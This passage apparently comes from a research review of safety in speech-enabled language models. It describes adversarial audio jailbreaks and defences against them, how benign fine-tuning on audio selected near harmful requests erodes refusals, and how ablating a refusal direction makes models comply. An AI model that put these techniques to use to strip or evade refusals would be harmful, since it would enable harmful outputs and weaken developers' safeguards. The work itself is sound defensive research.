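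Added noise is a weaker defence against an attacker who knows about it and allows for it. When Peri and colleagues tested noise at 24 decibels on one Flan-T5 model, ordinary altered recordings succeeded 2.5% of the time, while recordings made to overcome the noise succeeded 68.2% of the time. The attacker had to make much louder changes, with an average speech-to-change ratio of 10 decibels, so the changes had a tenth of the energy of the speech.

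An audible disturbance may reveal a command hidden in a video that other people will play, but a user who makes a recording to get a harmful answer has nobody to hide the disturbance from. Against such a user, the defence reduced attack success only from about 91% to 68%, and Peri and colleagues acknowledge that a more persistent attacker could do better.

### Training on altered recordings

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Alexos, Peri and colleagues, in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, a paper from the Interspeech conference of 2025, applied it to speech models. In the coin example, the developer would alter the recording of "How does the vanishing coin trick work?" until the current model gives away the secret, and then train the model to answer that altered recording with a refusal. The updated model has different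 weak points, so the developer computes new changes and trains again. In symbols, the training seeks

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x + \delta_\theta)\big]$$

where $x$ is the original recording and $\delta_\theta$ is the change that the attack finds against the model's current weights $\theta$. Rounds of this alternated with rounds of ordinary training on harmless spoken questions, so that the model would not forget how to be helpful.

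The harmful part of the training data was small, at 6,600 synthetic recordings or about four hours of speech, against 150 hours of harmless questions. The researchers compared the result with ordinary safety tuning on the same harmful recordings, unaltered. These are the shares of safe answers for the larger of their two models, which has 3 billion parameters, in percent:

| Training | Clean recordings | Altered recordings |
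|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 59.1 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 97.0 | 48.5 |
| Adversarial training | 100.0 | 71.2 |

After ordinary safety tuning, the model refuses almost all harmful requests in clean recordings, but it loses half of those refusals under attack. Adversarial training preserves considerably more of them. The attacker had full access to the defended model, including its new weights, and could therefore adapt to the defence. However, the attack was of the same kind used in training, and other kinds may work better.

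The smaller model, with 800 million parameters, improved from 7.6% to at best 33.3% safe answers. The paper bases its claim of a 300% relative improvement on this result, but the model still answered unsafely two thirds of the time. Results also depended heavily on the amount of harmless data. With 25,000 harmless recordings, the larger model gave safe answers only 18.2% of the time, worse than with ordinary tuning, and it needed all 160,000 to reach 71.2%. The smaller model did best with 50,000, so a developer would have to find the right mix for each model.

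The test was also small, with 66 synthetic questions, so 71.2% means 47 safe answers and 48.5% means 32. The model judge flagged only 65% of the answers that people labelled unsafe, so true safety is probably lower than reported. Dividing the reported unsafe rates by 0.65 would not correct them, however. The untuned model's unsafe rate of 87.9% would become 135%, so the judge must have missed a smaller share of that model's unsafe answers.

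Alexos and colleagues measured relevance but not general helpfulness. Relevance was slightly higher after adversarial training (86%) than after ordinary tuning (83%). But all the test questions were harmful, and the study closely followed the Amazon team's earlier judging instructions, under which a refusal counts as relevant. These results therefore don't show whether adversarial training causes over-refusal.

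### Repairing the model's internal activations

Djanibekov and colleagues left the weights alone and intervened while the model was running. Inside the encoder and the backbone, each neuron outputs a number, its activation, at every position in the input. The researchers suspected that altered recordings work through a minority of neurons that react strongly to the change. To find them, they ran the clean and altered versions of a recording and averaged the difference for each neuron $i$ in layer $l$ over the $L$ positions:

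$$\Delta A_i^l = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{n=1}^{L} \big| A_i^l(x_n + \delta_n) - A_i^l(x_n) \big|$$

They then corrected the most sensitive neurons in one of three ways. Here is one neuron at three positions, with invented numbers:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recording | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Altered recording | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After patching | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
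| After adding a bias of 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| After pruning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average difference is about 0.53. Patching restores the clean values, adding a bias shifts the altered ones, and pruning silences the neuron. All three methods only try to remove the effect of the change so that the model's existing refusals can work, unlike steering methods, which push the model towards refusing.

The table gives results for Qwen2-Audio. A language model rated usefulness from 1 to 10 on open questions about speech, music and other sounds, and the word error rate is for clear read speech:

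| Defence | Safe answers to altered recordings | Usefulness | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.6% |
| Denoising software alone | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.4% |
| White noise, lightest setting | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.3% |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.9% |
| Patching 5% of backbone neurons | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.2% |
| Bias on 0.1% of encoder neurons | 100.0% | 5.97 | 85.9% |

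The model in the last row gets 86% of words wrong, so it isn't safe in any useful sense. The researchers checked answers by matching phrases, which counted garbled answers as safe. Pruning in the backbone was a poor trade-off, since silencing 20% of its neurons gave 90.4% safe answers but lowered usefulness to 5.64.

Patching the backbone appears to be the best of these defences, with high safety and no visible loss of usefulness, but the two figures in its row come from different versions of the method. To measure safety, Djanibekov and colleagues patched in activations from the original clean recording, which a real system would not have. To measure usefulness, they approximated the clean recording with denoising software. Denoising alone made 99.2% of answers safe, so the version that uses it may well be safe too, but the study doesn't report that figure. That version would also triple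 the computation for each answer, not counting the denoising itself.

The altered recordings in this test came from attacks on the undefended model. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that a defence that withstands an attacker with full access to the model will also withstand weaker ones. That would be true if the attacker had taken the defence into account, but the study reports no such test. The noise defence looked just as good until someone tested it against an attacker who did. I trust the 71% from adversarial training more than the 96% from patching, even though the models and requests differ, because the attacker in the adversarial training study had access to the defended model.

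### What developers train on and measure

Microsoft's safety training for Phi-4-Multimodal resembles Amazon's. According to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, the written safety data included public preference datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness (the kind of data PKU-SafeRLHF provides) and several datasets that Microsoft built. The spoken version contained only voices. This is a significant gap because the Monash team found that attaching noise or silence to a typed question could change whether a model refused it.

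Microsoft's model had a 3.25% rate of harmful answers to spoken prompts, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. Both figures come from the same test, which used plain conversations in which a simulated user tried to draw out violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content. When Microsoft added known jailbreak wordings to its typed test, harmful answers fell from 4% to 2.25%, apparently because the model recognised the wordings. Microsoft reports no equivalent result for speech and no rate for altered recordings. Its red team, a separate group that looked for failures by hand, found the model more susceptible when they manipulated the context or used persuasion. Persuasion worked mostly in French and Italian.

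Aloufi and colleagues found that Phi-4-Multimodal's answers tended to be more toxic when the prompt was spoken than when it was typed, while Qwen2-Audio showed the opposite tendency. The differences were small, but they are a reason not to conclude from Microsoft's lower rate for speech that spoken prompts are safer.

Microsoft tested whether models guess personal facts from a speaker's voice, a risk that exists only in speech. It asked them to infer 12 attributes, such as religion, medical conditions and age, from recordings whose words gave no obvious clue. Phi-4-Multimodal guessed in 27% of cases and Qwen2-Audio in 49%. A written instruction cut Phi-4-Multimodal's rate to 0.4%, so this problem is much easier to fix than altered recordings.

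OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers two voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. It states that their safety training used the same infrastructure as the company's flagship models but gives almost no detail about the data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was spoken. Separate software checks the conversation as it happens and can interrupt the model or end the call. *AudioGuard* also uses checks outside the model.

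OpenAI tested the models on difficult prompts from real users who had agreed to share their audio, and on synthetic ones that it wrote from its safety policies. These are some of the scores for GPT-Live-1 and the model it replaced, where 1 is best:

| Category | Real prompts, old model | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, old model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
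| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The gains on illicit behaviour are large, but the comparison favours the new model. OpenAI built the test on real prompts around cases that the old models handled badly, so even a new model that was no better overall would get some of them right. The synthetic prompts favour the new model in a similar way. It is also unclear whether the models received the real prompts as sound, because the card describes transcribing the audio before generating an answer. The fall on emotional reliance was not statistically significant.

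People inside and outside OpenAI also tested the models by hand without the external checks, including with audio-specific perturbations. OpenAI reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes for the problems they found, but it gives no success rate for altered recordings.

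## How fine-tuning on harmless audio weakens refusals

Developers who download an open speech model often train it further on their own recordings, for example to help it understand regional accents. This fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if all the recordings and answers are harmless. Researchers already knew of the problem in text models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (April 2026), by Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, tested for it in three speech models. In the worst case, training on about 1,500 factual questions increased the number of harmful answers a model gave to 520 spoken AdvBench requests from 24 to 453.

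### Models, training data and tests

All three models use encoders from the Whisper family. Audio Flamingo 3 passes the encoder's output through a two-layer projector, Kimi-Audio combines it with the output of a second encoder that quantizes speech, and Qwen2.5-Omni gives it to the backbone unmodified. Roh and colleagues froze the encoders and adapted the backbones with LoRA.

The main training set was SD-QA, which has 6,083 factual questions spoken by people from 11 English accent regions. Training also used GC Accents (600 factual questions, each in 11 synthetic accents), MMSU (3,000 multiple-choice questions) and MELD, whose answers include written reasoning. For testing, Google's text-to-speech software read out harmful requests, and a model judge labelled the written answers.

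One of the study's two tests was AdvBench, which earlier results showed to be easy. The study calls the other SafetyBench and describes 939 prompts, but *SafetyBench* (2023) has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories. The study almost certainly used the dataset from *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) and cited the wrong paper, because that dataset has 939 questions in the same five risk areas, with identical counts of 248, 243, 176, 155 and 117.

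Some Do-Not-Answer questions are mild, including 50 that treat the chatbot as a human and 63 about harm from bad information in areas such as medicine and law. Do-Not-Answer counts an answer as safe if it disputes the question's premise or gives general advice with a suitable disclaimer, so a model can answer safely without refusing.

### Closeness to harmful requests

Roh and colleagues expected harmless recordings to do more damage if they resembled harmful ones. They turned each recording into a vector $e$ and computed the cosine distance between every harmless recording $i$ and every harmful recording $j$. Each harmless recording's score was the distance to its nearest harmful neighbour:

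$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}, \qquad d_{\min}(i) = \min_j d(i,j)$$

Suppose two forbidden questions about conjuring have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A harmless question about coin collecting with the vector (0.8, 0.6) is 0.2 from the first and 0.4 from the second, so its score is the smaller distance, 0.2. The researchers trained each model on the 25%, 50% or 75% of recordings with the lowest scores, and on random samples of the same sizes.

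The result depends on which encoder produces the vectors, and they tried four kinds:

- For meaning, Whisper transcribed the recording and Sentence-BERT, a text encoder, turned the transcript into a vector.
- For sound, they used WavLM, a speech encoder whose vectors emphasise the speaker, intonation and recording conditions.
- For meaning and sound together, they used the encoder of the large version of Whisper.
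- They also used each model's own encoder.

These measures only selected the recordings. In the main experiments, the models always trained on audio.

Matching recordings by meaning produces pairs that make sense to a person. For example, a factual question about the group behind the September 11 attacks is nearest to a request about terrorists infiltrating a government agency. Pairs matched by Whisper's vectors are much harder to interpret. A question about when the polio vaccine was developed is nearest to a request for hacking instructions, at a distance of 0.015. Some GC Accents recordings had a distance of 0.000 from harmful recordings with completely different words. The vectors are averages over a whole recording and evidently keep little information about the words, so the combined measure may mostly capture voice and recording style.

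### From 4.62% to 87.12%, and some improvements

These are the attack success rates on spoken AdvBench after training on a quarter of SD-QA, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Random quarter | Closest by own encoder | Closest by meaning | Closest by sound | Closest by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 58.08 | 87.12 | 34.62 | 33.08 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 14.81 | 20.19 | 2.88 | 21.35 |
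| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 30.09 | 9.42 | 23.46 | 30.09 |

The maximum attack success rate, 87.12%, comes from Kimi-Audio trained on the quarter of SD-QA closest in meaning to harmful requests. The rate was 27.50% after training on the closest half and 16.92% after training on the closest three quarters. Training on a random quarter hardly changed the model.

For the model that reached 87.12%, attack success rose much less on Do-Not-Answer, from 14.16% to 26.30%. This may be because, in its examples, the study measures how close recordings are to AdvBench requests. If the researchers selected all the training data this way, they chose the recordings most likely to cause failures on the requests they then tested. Someone fine-tuning a model on ordinary data would be unlikely to get such a selection by chance.

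Fine-tuning on random samples, which better reflect ordinary use, raised attack success in 15 of 18 comparisons across the three models, three sample sizes and two tests. Kimi-Audio had the largest increase, reaching 32.69% attack success on AdvBench after training on a random three quarters of SD-QA.

Several other conditions had little effect or made the models safer:

- Audio Flamingo 3 improved from 7.69% to between 2.88% and 3.65% after training on the SD-QA recordings closest in sound.
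- After training on selected MMSU recordings, it stayed at about 7%. Qwen2.5-Omni stayed below 2% after training on either MMSU or GC Accents.
- Training on MELD left Audio Flamingo 3 between 7.69% and 8.27% and Qwen2.5-Omni at no more than 1.15%. Both models improved on Do-Not-Answer.

Roh and colleagues suggest that MELD did little damage because the models learned to reason before answering. They give an example in which Qwen2.5-Omni starts to comply and then corrects itself. This is plausible, but MELD also differs from the other datasets in content, and nobody trained on it with the reasoning removed. MMSU did substantial damage to Kimi-Audio, which reached 71.15% after training on the quarter of it closest by the combined measure.

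Closeness to harmful requests can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on the half of SD-QA closest in sound to harmful requests lowered attack success to 2.88%, and fine-tuning on the farthest half lowered it to 1.73%. These two halves make up the whole dataset, yet a random half raised attack success to 18.27%. The study gives one result per condition, so we don't know how much each would change with another random seed. I trust the general finding that harmless training often weakens refusals more than the ranking of the selection methods.

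### Does the encoder determine which recordings do damage?

Roh and colleagues argue that the most damaging kind of closeness depends on what information reaches the backbone. In Kimi-Audio, quantization removes much of the detail about the speaker but keeps the content, so closeness in meaning does the most damage. In Audio Flamingo 3, the projector discards much of the acoustic detail, so closeness in sound does no damage. Qwen2.5-Omni passes acoustic detail to the backbone, and recordings close in sound weaken its refusals more than recordings close in meaning.

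Training on the recordings closest in sound made Audio Flamingo 3 safer and Qwen2.5-Omni less safe at all three sample sizes and on both tests. The other rankings varied more with sample size. The study reports that the combined measure was the most damaging for Audio Flamingo 3, but with a quarter of the data it produced only six more harmful answers than closeness in meaning. With three quarters of the data, closeness in meaning did more damage, at 32.12% against 23.08%.

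The training settings also differed between models. Kimi-Audio's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times Audio Flamingo 3's, and Kimi-Audio went through the data five times instead of three. This could explain why fine-tuning damaged it most. To test the role of the encoder, researchers would need to train the models with several learning rates and random seeds and check whether the rankings hold.

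### Recognising harm without refusing

Since the encoder is frozen, it produces the same vectors for a harmful request before and after fine-tuning. The loss of refusals must therefore come from changes in the backbone. Roh and colleagues propose that the LoRA updates suppress a refusal signal in the late layers, but that the model still detects harmful requests.

To measure this signal, they recorded the backbone's internal state $h$ at the last position of each AdvBench request. They averaged the states for the requests that the original model refused, $\mathcal{R}$, and subtracted the average for those it complied with, $\mathcal{C}$:

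$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{R}} h_x^{(\ell)} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{C}} h_x^{(\ell)}, \qquad p^{(\ell)}(x) = h_x^{(\ell)} \cdot \frac{r^{(\ell)}}{\|r^{(\ell)}\|}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer. A high value of $p$ means that the state points in the direction associated with refusal. The researchers kept this direction fixed and measured the fine-tuned models along it. They also trained the two models on written transcripts of the same questions. These are some of the results, with the SD-QA questions selected by meaning:

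| Model and training | Average signal at layer 26 | Attack success on spoken AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, original | 186 | 7.69% |
| Audio, closest quarter | 34 | 20.19% |
| Audio, closest three quarters | 8 | 32.12% |
| Text, closest quarter | Near the original | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 310 | 0.19% |
| Audio, closest quarter | 37 | 9.42% |
| Text, closest quarter | 42 | 16.35% |

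The results for Audio Flamingo 3 fit the explanation well. The signal falls as harmful answers become more common, and training on written versions of the same questions leaves it almost intact. The study attributes this to the projector's separation of audio from text. However, all the tests used spoken requests, so text training may have weakened refusals of typed requests without the tests detecting it.

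The evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni is weaker. The study reports that text training suppresses the signal more deeply, but the layer-26 value after text training with the closest quarter is slightly higher than after audio training, even though the model gave more harmful answers. The measured direction is also doubtful because the original Qwen2.5-Omni complied with only one AdvBench request, so the direction reflects anything unusual about that request as well as the difference between refusing and complying. The researchers had 40 such requests for Audio Flamingo 3.

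Even a good correlation wouldn't establish that the weakened signal causes the loss of refusals. A stronger test would be to restore the signal in a fine-tuned model and check whether the refusals return. The measurements also don't show that the damage is in the late layers' weights. The LoRA updates weren't restricted to those layers, so changes earlier in the backbone may have weakened a signal that only becomes visible in the late layers.

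The claim that the models still recognise harm needs separate evidence. An unchanged encoder means that the backbone receives the same information about the sound, but recognising harm happens in the backbone. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer a way to test this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In three text models, they found that the internal state at the last token of the user's instruction mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the state at the end of the whole input, after the formatting that follows the instruction, mainly reflects whether the model will refuse.

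Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned text models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept such requests, but the internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. This makes it plausible that speech models can also recognize harmful requests without refusing them. It also counts against the speech study's claim that the pattern is structurally distinct from that in text models, although Zhao and colleagues trained on harmful examples rather than harmless ones. Roh and colleagues measured only the last input position, which probably reflects refusal more than recognition.

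### A system prompt, distant data and noise

The simplest remedy in the study is a written system prompt telling the model to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests. These are the attack success rates for one fine-tuned version of each model, in percent:

| Model | AdvBench, without prompt | AdvBench, with prompt | Do-Not-Answer, without prompt | Do-Not-Answer, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
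| Kimi-Audio | 65.58 | 0.00 | 17.78 | 0.43 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.42 | 0.00 | 21.41 | 5.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.09 | 0.58 | 24.92 | 5.92 |

This is a large effect for one short instruction. The researchers describe these as the most vulnerable versions, but each model had a more vulnerable one on AdvBench, including the Kimi-Audio version at 87.12%. They also didn't report over-refusal with the prompt in place. If a model given the prompt still answers harmless requests, its refusals are good evidence that it can recognise harm.

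Another option is to fine-tune on the recordings farthest from harmful requests. When distance was measured by meaning, Kimi-Audio's rates on AdvBench were between 0.19% and 3.27% and Audio Flamingo 3's were between 2.31% and 3.27%, all below their starting rates. But Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose from 0.19% to between 1.73% and 9.62%. Measuring distance by sound gave mixed results for Kimi-Audio, with one rate of 21.54%. A developer would also have to discard part of the training data, and it's unclear from the study whether the models learned their new task as well without it.

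When the researchers added café noise to the recordings that had produced the 87.12% result, Kimi-Audio's rate after training was 0.96%, and with traffic noise it was 18.46%. They suggest that the voices in the café made the recordings less like the single-speaker harmful ones, but they call this experiment exploratory. The system prompt is the better first choice because it needs no retraining and worked on all three models.

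### Is it just forgetting?

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a study of text models, treats the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning as one form of it. This fits how harmless fine-tuning works, because the model practises answering questions and never practises refusing. But if refusals fade along with other abilities, a developer could track safety by measuring general ability.

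Roh and colleagues tested general ability with spoken reasoning problems. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.4% for Kimi-Audio and from 52.5% to 48.5% for Audio Flamingo 3, and rose slightly for Qwen2.5-Omni. They conclude that the loss of safety was not part of a general decline in ability. The result for Qwen2.5-Omni supports this, but all four kinds of problem have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%. Audio Flamingo 3 started only about 2.5 points above that, so the test could show little decline, and Kimi-Audio lost more than a third of its lead over guessing.

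Other studies compare finished speech models with their text backbones. *Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) tested whether models follow typed instructions about the form of an answer, such as writing in capital letters. In relative terms, SALMONN followed 50% fewer of these instructions than its backbone, DiVA 18% fewer and DeSTA2 4% fewer. DiVA still refused 98% of spoken AdvBench requests in VoiceBench, so a model can lose some of its ability to follow instructions and continue to refuse nearly all harmful requests.

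Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, trained a model with LLaMA-Omni's design on speech. Its accuracy on typed factual questions fell only from 58.7% to 55.7%. When the same questions were spoken, it answered 38.7% correctly, about 70% of its typed accuracy. In VoiceBench, LLaMA-Omni's spoken refusal rate was only 11% of its typed refusal rate. These are separately trained models, but the difference is far too large to explain as an equal loss of all abilities.

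*Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured both ability and safety with typed tests. Most of the image and video models it tested were worse at mathematics and less safe than their backbones. However, one version of Qwen2-VL was safer than its backbone, with an attack success rate of 11.4% against 15.9%, even though its mathematics score was lower, at 49.8% against 60.0%. Qwen2-Audio also looks safer than Qwen-7B-Chat, with an attack success rate of 0.0% against 8.2%, but Lu and colleagues and VoiceBench both list a different version of Qwen-7B as its backbone.

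Safety loss is forgetting in the broad sense, but a test of general ability is a poor substitute for a test of refusals. Research on forgetting is still useful for finding remedies. When Lu and colleagues reduced the strength of SALMONN's LoRA weights to an eighth, without retraining, its loss of instruction-following shrank from 50% to 8%, so the LoRA weights had mostly overridden the ability rather than erased it. However, the word error rate rose from 2.6% to 11.1%. Researchers could try the same on the fine-tuned Kimi-Audio to see whether its refusals return before it loses what it learned.

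Testing refusals during training would also help. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, trained three speech models on Chinese dialects with the encoders and projectors frozen. At a moderate learning rate, recognition collapsed within the first few updates in all three models and then recovered in two. The loss on held-out recordings, which developers usually monitor, gave little sign of how severe the collapse was. Changing the early updates avoided the collapse, but errors on standard Mandarin still rose later. At the lowest learning rate, one model learned the dialects with almost no loss of Mandarin. The study didn't test safety, but a developer could run a few dozen harmful and harmless spoken requests at each checkpoint and stop when the refusals start to change.

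## The refusal signal inside audio models and attempts to strengthen it

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* tracked refusal along a single direction in a model's internal activations, an idea that comes from research on text models. Two other papers apply this idea to speech. One removes the signal at different points in the model to find where refusals depend on it, and the other, SARSteer, tries to strengthen it. Their findings seem to conflict on whether recordings of harmful requests can supply a usable direction, but much of the conflict is explained by one paper removing the signal and the other trying to strengthen it.

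### Refusal as a direction in text models

At each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers, its activation, for every position in the input. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over a set of harmful instructions $\mathcal{H}$ and a set of harmless ones $\mathcal{S}$, and subtracted one average from the other:

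$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} h(x)$$

They used 128 instructions of each kind and 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two forbidden questions about conjuring give (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 4). Two harmless questions about coin collecting give (1, 0) and (3, 0), which average to (2, 0). The difference $r$ between the averages is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). To score an activation, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the products. The forbidden average scores 6.2 and the harmless average scores 1.2. The harmless question at (1, 0) scores 0.6. Adding $r$ moves it to (4, 4), which scores 5.6, close to the forbidden average.

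When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the models' activations for 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse them. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. When the researchers removed the direction, the models refused harmful instructions less often. Because these experiments changed the signal directly, they are stronger evidence that it affects refusal than a correlation would be.

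### Where speech models depend on the signal

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, looked for the same kind of direction in five speech models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral-Mini, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5. They used 588 harmful requests in 14 categories, 498 of them from AdvBench, and had one synthetic voice read them out. They paired each request with a harmless one on the same subject, written from a template. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they also gave the backbone the same requests as text.

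They fitted the directions on ten categories and tested them on the other four, which contained 238 pairs. (Audio Flamingo 3 was an exception, with a direction fitted and tested on the same 41 refused requests.) To measure refusal, they compared the model's scores $z_t$ for first words that usually open a refusal, $\mathcal{R}$, such as "Sorry", with its scores for words that usually open a compliant answer, $\mathcal{C}$, such as "Sure":

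$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}$$

At $G = 0$ the two kinds of opening are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 2.7. The table shows how much this margin changed for harmful recordings when the researchers removed the fitted direction at one point in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers:

| Where they removed the direction | Change in refusal margin |
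|---|---|
| Projector | −0.01 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

At layer 16, the average margin fell from 6.85 to −0.25, which lowers the odds of a refusal from roughly 940 to 1 to slightly below even. Removing random directions changed the margin by no more than 0.02. The effect was still about half its maximum at layer 26, so it extends to the late layers where *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* found a weakened signal in the same model. That study estimated Qwen2.5-Omni's direction from only one answered request, so the newer result is much more reliable.

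The audio parts still matter despite the tiny effect at the projector, since blanking out the encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7 in a small test with 16 recordings. Each audio vector covers a fraction of a second, whereas the harm in a request usually depends on several words together, so a single direction in the individual vectors is unlikely to capture it. Removing 16 dimensions at the projector instead of one still had only 2% of the effect at layer 16. Foo and Lee acknowledge that the audio parts could carry the information in a more spread-out form.

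### Which conclusions are causal

At layer 8, the direction separated harmful from harmless recordings almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, yet removing it there hardly affected the margin. Being able to separate the two kinds of request with a plot or classifier therefore doesn't show which layers a refusal depends on, and the cluster plots in JALMBench and the Monash study have the same limitation. Layer 8 may still contribute something. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, but layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so this test doesn't show what the earlier layers contribute.

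It is also uncertain what the direction represents. The harmful requests were mostly naturally worded commands and the harmless ones came from templates, so the direction may partly encode the difference in style. When Foo and Lee refitted it using naturally worded harmless requests from XSTest, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. They also fitted eight directions to differences between sets of harmless requests, which should not reflect harmfulness. These changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but one changed it by 1.89, slightly more than the corrected effect. The contrast between layers remained after the correction, since layer 8 moved by only −0.03. Foo and Lee reasonably call the direction "refusal-linked" and don't claim that it represents harmfulness.

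After removing the direction, the researchers added back each request's original value along it and recovered 95% of the lost margin. A high recovery was nearly guaranteed, because at the position where the model generates its first word, this step restores almost exactly what they had removed. Adding the direction to harmless requests was a more useful test, and it raised the margin by 7.24.

A change in the first word need not change the answer. These are the results for all five models:

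| Model | Harmful requests refused | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins, so they may have leaned towards refusal even after the change. However, the before and after figures come from separate runs, so subtracting them gives only a rough estimate. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral-Mini refused too few harmful requests to pass the study's safety check. The researchers dropped a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing, consistent with its results on VoiceBench and JALMBench.

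The first-word margin therefore depends causally on a direction in the middle and late layers of the backbone. Foo and Lee don't claim to have found where the model computes a refusal. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni also don't establish that it inherited its refusals from text training, because the backbone they examined had already been trained on audio. DeSTA2.5 is a clearer case of inheritance, since its developers kept the backbone frozen. But it also receives a transcript of the speech, so its refusals may be responses to text.

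### Why steering with recordings seemed to fail

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it answers. Lin and colleagues first tried two vectors computed from recordings of 100 of their Figstep pairs. Each pair consists of a harmful request and a harmless counterpart written by DeepSeek-R1, a text model. They kept another 250 Figstep pairs and 520 AdvBench pairs for testing.

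The first vector was the average activation for the harmless counterparts of harmful requests minus the average for the harmful requests themselves. The second was the average for harmful requests that the model refused minus the average for those it answered. Both made Qwen2-Audio much less safe, raising its attack success rate on Figstep from 51.6% to 84.0% with the first vector and 90.8% with the second.

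Lin and colleagues conclude that safety steering can't be done on speech activations. They observed that typed harmful and harmless requests overlap in early layers and separate later, whereas spoken harmful and harmless requests are far apart in every layer. They argue that this leaves no valid path from one group to the other.

The first vector doesn't support that conclusion. It is harmless minus harmful, the reverse of the difference that made Arditi and colleagues' models refuse. In our example it would be (−3, −4), which moves a forbidden question to where the harmless ones are. If a model refuses because a request looks harmful, making the request look harmless should weaken the refusal. That is what happened in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the reported rates imply that refusals of harmful Figstep requests fell from about 44% to 2%. The audio direction therefore seems to have had a strong effect,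 but the opposite of the intended one.

The second vector is better evidence for the claim, because it does point from answering to refusing. It made four of the six models tested with it worse on Figstep, but it lowered the attack success rate from 34.0% to 26.8% for Voxtral-Mini and from 62.8% to 46.4% for the base version of Qwen2-Audio. The vector also depends on how each model split only 100 requests between answering and refusing, so a model that refuses nearly all of them leaves few answered ones to average.

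### How SARSteer works

Lin and colleagues then built a vector from typed refusal text. It takes three steps, repeated at every layer of the backbone.

First, they play each of the 100 harmful recordings twice. The typed instruction is the same both times, except that the second time it ends with "I cannot assist with that." They subtract the average activation without this sentence from the average with it:

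$$\hat v = \mu_{\text{with refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{without}}$$

Both runs use the same recordings, so the difference between them mainly reflects the typed refusal. Because the speech model processes sound in both runs, this direction is not transferred from a text model.

Second, they remove the part of the vector that overlaps with harmless requests. They collect the activations for the 100 harmless twins and use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. With the top ten directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, they keep only

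$$\hat v_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,\hat v$$

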